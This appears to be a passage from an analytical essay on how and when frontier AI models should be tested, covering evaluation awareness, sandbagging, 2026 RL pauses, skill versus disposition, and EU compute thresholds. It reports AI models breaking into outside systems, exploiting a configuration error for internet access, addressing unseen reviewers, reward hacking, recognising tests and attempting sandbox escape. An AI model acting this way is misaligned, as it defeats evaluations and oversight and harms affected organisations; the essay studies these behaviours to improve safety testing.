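Loss also doesn't capture capabilities gained after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity, which Pachocki includes in a list of the metric's drawbacks reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's curve as barely moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. A developer who tested again only after a clear fall in loss would have missed most of that growth.

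Defenders of the elicitation account can make two points. Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its unknown minimum, small decreases will bring larger gains in intelligence. Also, nobody has shown how capable GPT-4's base model would have become with the RL methods and harnesses of 2025. The second point supports the account more than it supports the testing schedule, because testers in 2023 did not have those methods.

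Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Pachocki and Kaplan therefore describe RL in terms that fit opposing accounts, although Kaplan makes his remark in passing and gives no experiment to support it.

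### Tests that the model recognises

A model may recognise a late test as a test, a problem that early tests mostly avoid. The rate at which this happens, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI RL run in 2025. Researchers usually measure it from the model's written reasoning, so they miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. If the share of runs in which it recognises the test rose from 2% to 20.6% during RL, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%. The model would seem to have improved by a fifth, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. The distortion would be larger if the model mainly recognised the tests most likely to make it misbehave.

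A model that knows it is being tested can also spoil a test of skill by doing worse on purpose. The password experiments suggest that fine-tuning on the task is the best available remedy. Testing early helps too, because if a lightly trained checkpoint completes a hacking task and a later, stronger one fails it, the tester has reason to doubt the second result.

Fine-tuning can't correct a test of behaviour the way it can correct a test of capability, because training a model on the scenario changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure. Developers therefore have fewer ways to correct late tests of behaviour than late tests of capability.

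### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

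OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites these two developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned RL run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August.

Neither document attributes Astra's hacking skill to RL. In August, OpenAI described RL runs as high-risk because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. RL can therefore be the first stage at which a model uses a skill to do damage outside the company, even if it learned the skill earlier.

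OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, and only then required monitoring for all of Astra's work with tools. Before that, it had required monitoring only for RL training and evaluations. If testing had led to this finding earlier, the stricter rule would have applied earlier.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It reports that environments in which a model can cheat, or cannot succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but it does not claim that these environments taught Claude to hack.

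The company had acted on the same concern earlier in the year. In February it undid three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

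Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem, and explains it as reward hacking. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence that environments create skill, and much better evidence that developers think RL shapes how a model uses its skill.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

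During that pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those industries do.

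The guidelines cover RL training but not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Under them, developers should review training data with agents and by hand, penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further items, including approval by the head of safety and the chief scientist, and the ability to return to an earlier checkpoint.

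This schedule follows RL, as it should if skills come from RL environments, but OpenAI's reason for it is misaligned behaviour. If pretraining supplies most of the skill, as Pachocki believes, the model would already have it before the first safety case. OpenAI's later proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* covers part of that gap. It would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, which would be based on perplexity and other evaluations.

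Anthropic has also delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, and says it made that decision independently of any security incidents (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

### Skill and the disposition to persist

The harm a model might do in a given situation without anyone asking for it depends on two probabilities:

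P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Disposition is the probability that a model attempts an attack, and skill is the probability that it succeeds if it tries. When a person deliberately misuses a model and gets past its refusals, the model is almost certain to attempt the attack, so only skill matters. To test skill, evaluators therefore tell the model to carry out the attack. To test disposition, they give it some other task and check whether it attacks anyway.

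A new model can be better at cyberattacks than its predecessor but less likely to attempt them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which the models were given very hard tasks and could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to compromise those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

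Zero attempts is a strong result, but if a model makes no attempts in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 tests. A model that recognised the trap would also make no attempts.

An Anthropic experiment better isolates the effect of training. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulated scenarios, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Another language model invented the result of every tool call, so the experiment measured willingness to misbehave and cannot show whether the training made the model better at breaking into a real system.

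Persistence is harder to classify, because long tasks require it. Zhu and colleagues found that RL mainly taught their agents to recover from failed attempts. An agent that looks for another route after a failed test may also look for one after a blocked network connection, when nobody wants it to.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and limited internal use revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Short tests would probably have missed many of them, because a model has to meet an obstacle before it can persist despite it.

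Dispositions can also change quickly. Anthropic removed the habit of addressing a reviewer by undoing only three days of training. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of deception and of staying within its permissions, and OpenAI cancelled its release. But Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to run more RL on the same base model, so the company evidently thinks further training can correct the fault. Developers therefore need to test dispositions at RL checkpoints even if pretraining supplied the skill.

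Pretraining may affect dispositions too. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to work that ranged from pretraining interventions to more consistent grading during RL, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and before its public release. Pretraining and RL both happen during the research stage, so these reviews alone would not show when in training a skill or habit appeared.

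### How the EU counts training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce any risks found. The count is cumulative. According to the Act's preamble, it includes activities that enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and RL before release fits that description.

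A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to RL. If it used 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁴ for RL, the model would cross the threshold during RL. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

Other companies often do some of the RL. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out how much compute that was and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

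Cursor would be far above that limit with Composer 2.5, if regulators divided the compute in the same way as Cursor does.

Light training would fall far below the limit. The 18,500 transcripts in *daVinci-Dev* contain about 700 million tokens. Even if the base model had been pretrained on only 5 trillion tokens, the low end of Lambert's range, one pass over the transcripts would use about 0.014% as much compute, and ten passes would use 0.14%. The rule therefore catches a company that adds a great deal of RL, but not one that uses light training to bring out a skill the base model already has.

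OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its process for meeting the Act, also focuses on models in use. It assesses systemic risk in models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. That wording doesn't clearly cover a base model that hasn't started RL, which is when the first test should happen if the elicitation account is right.
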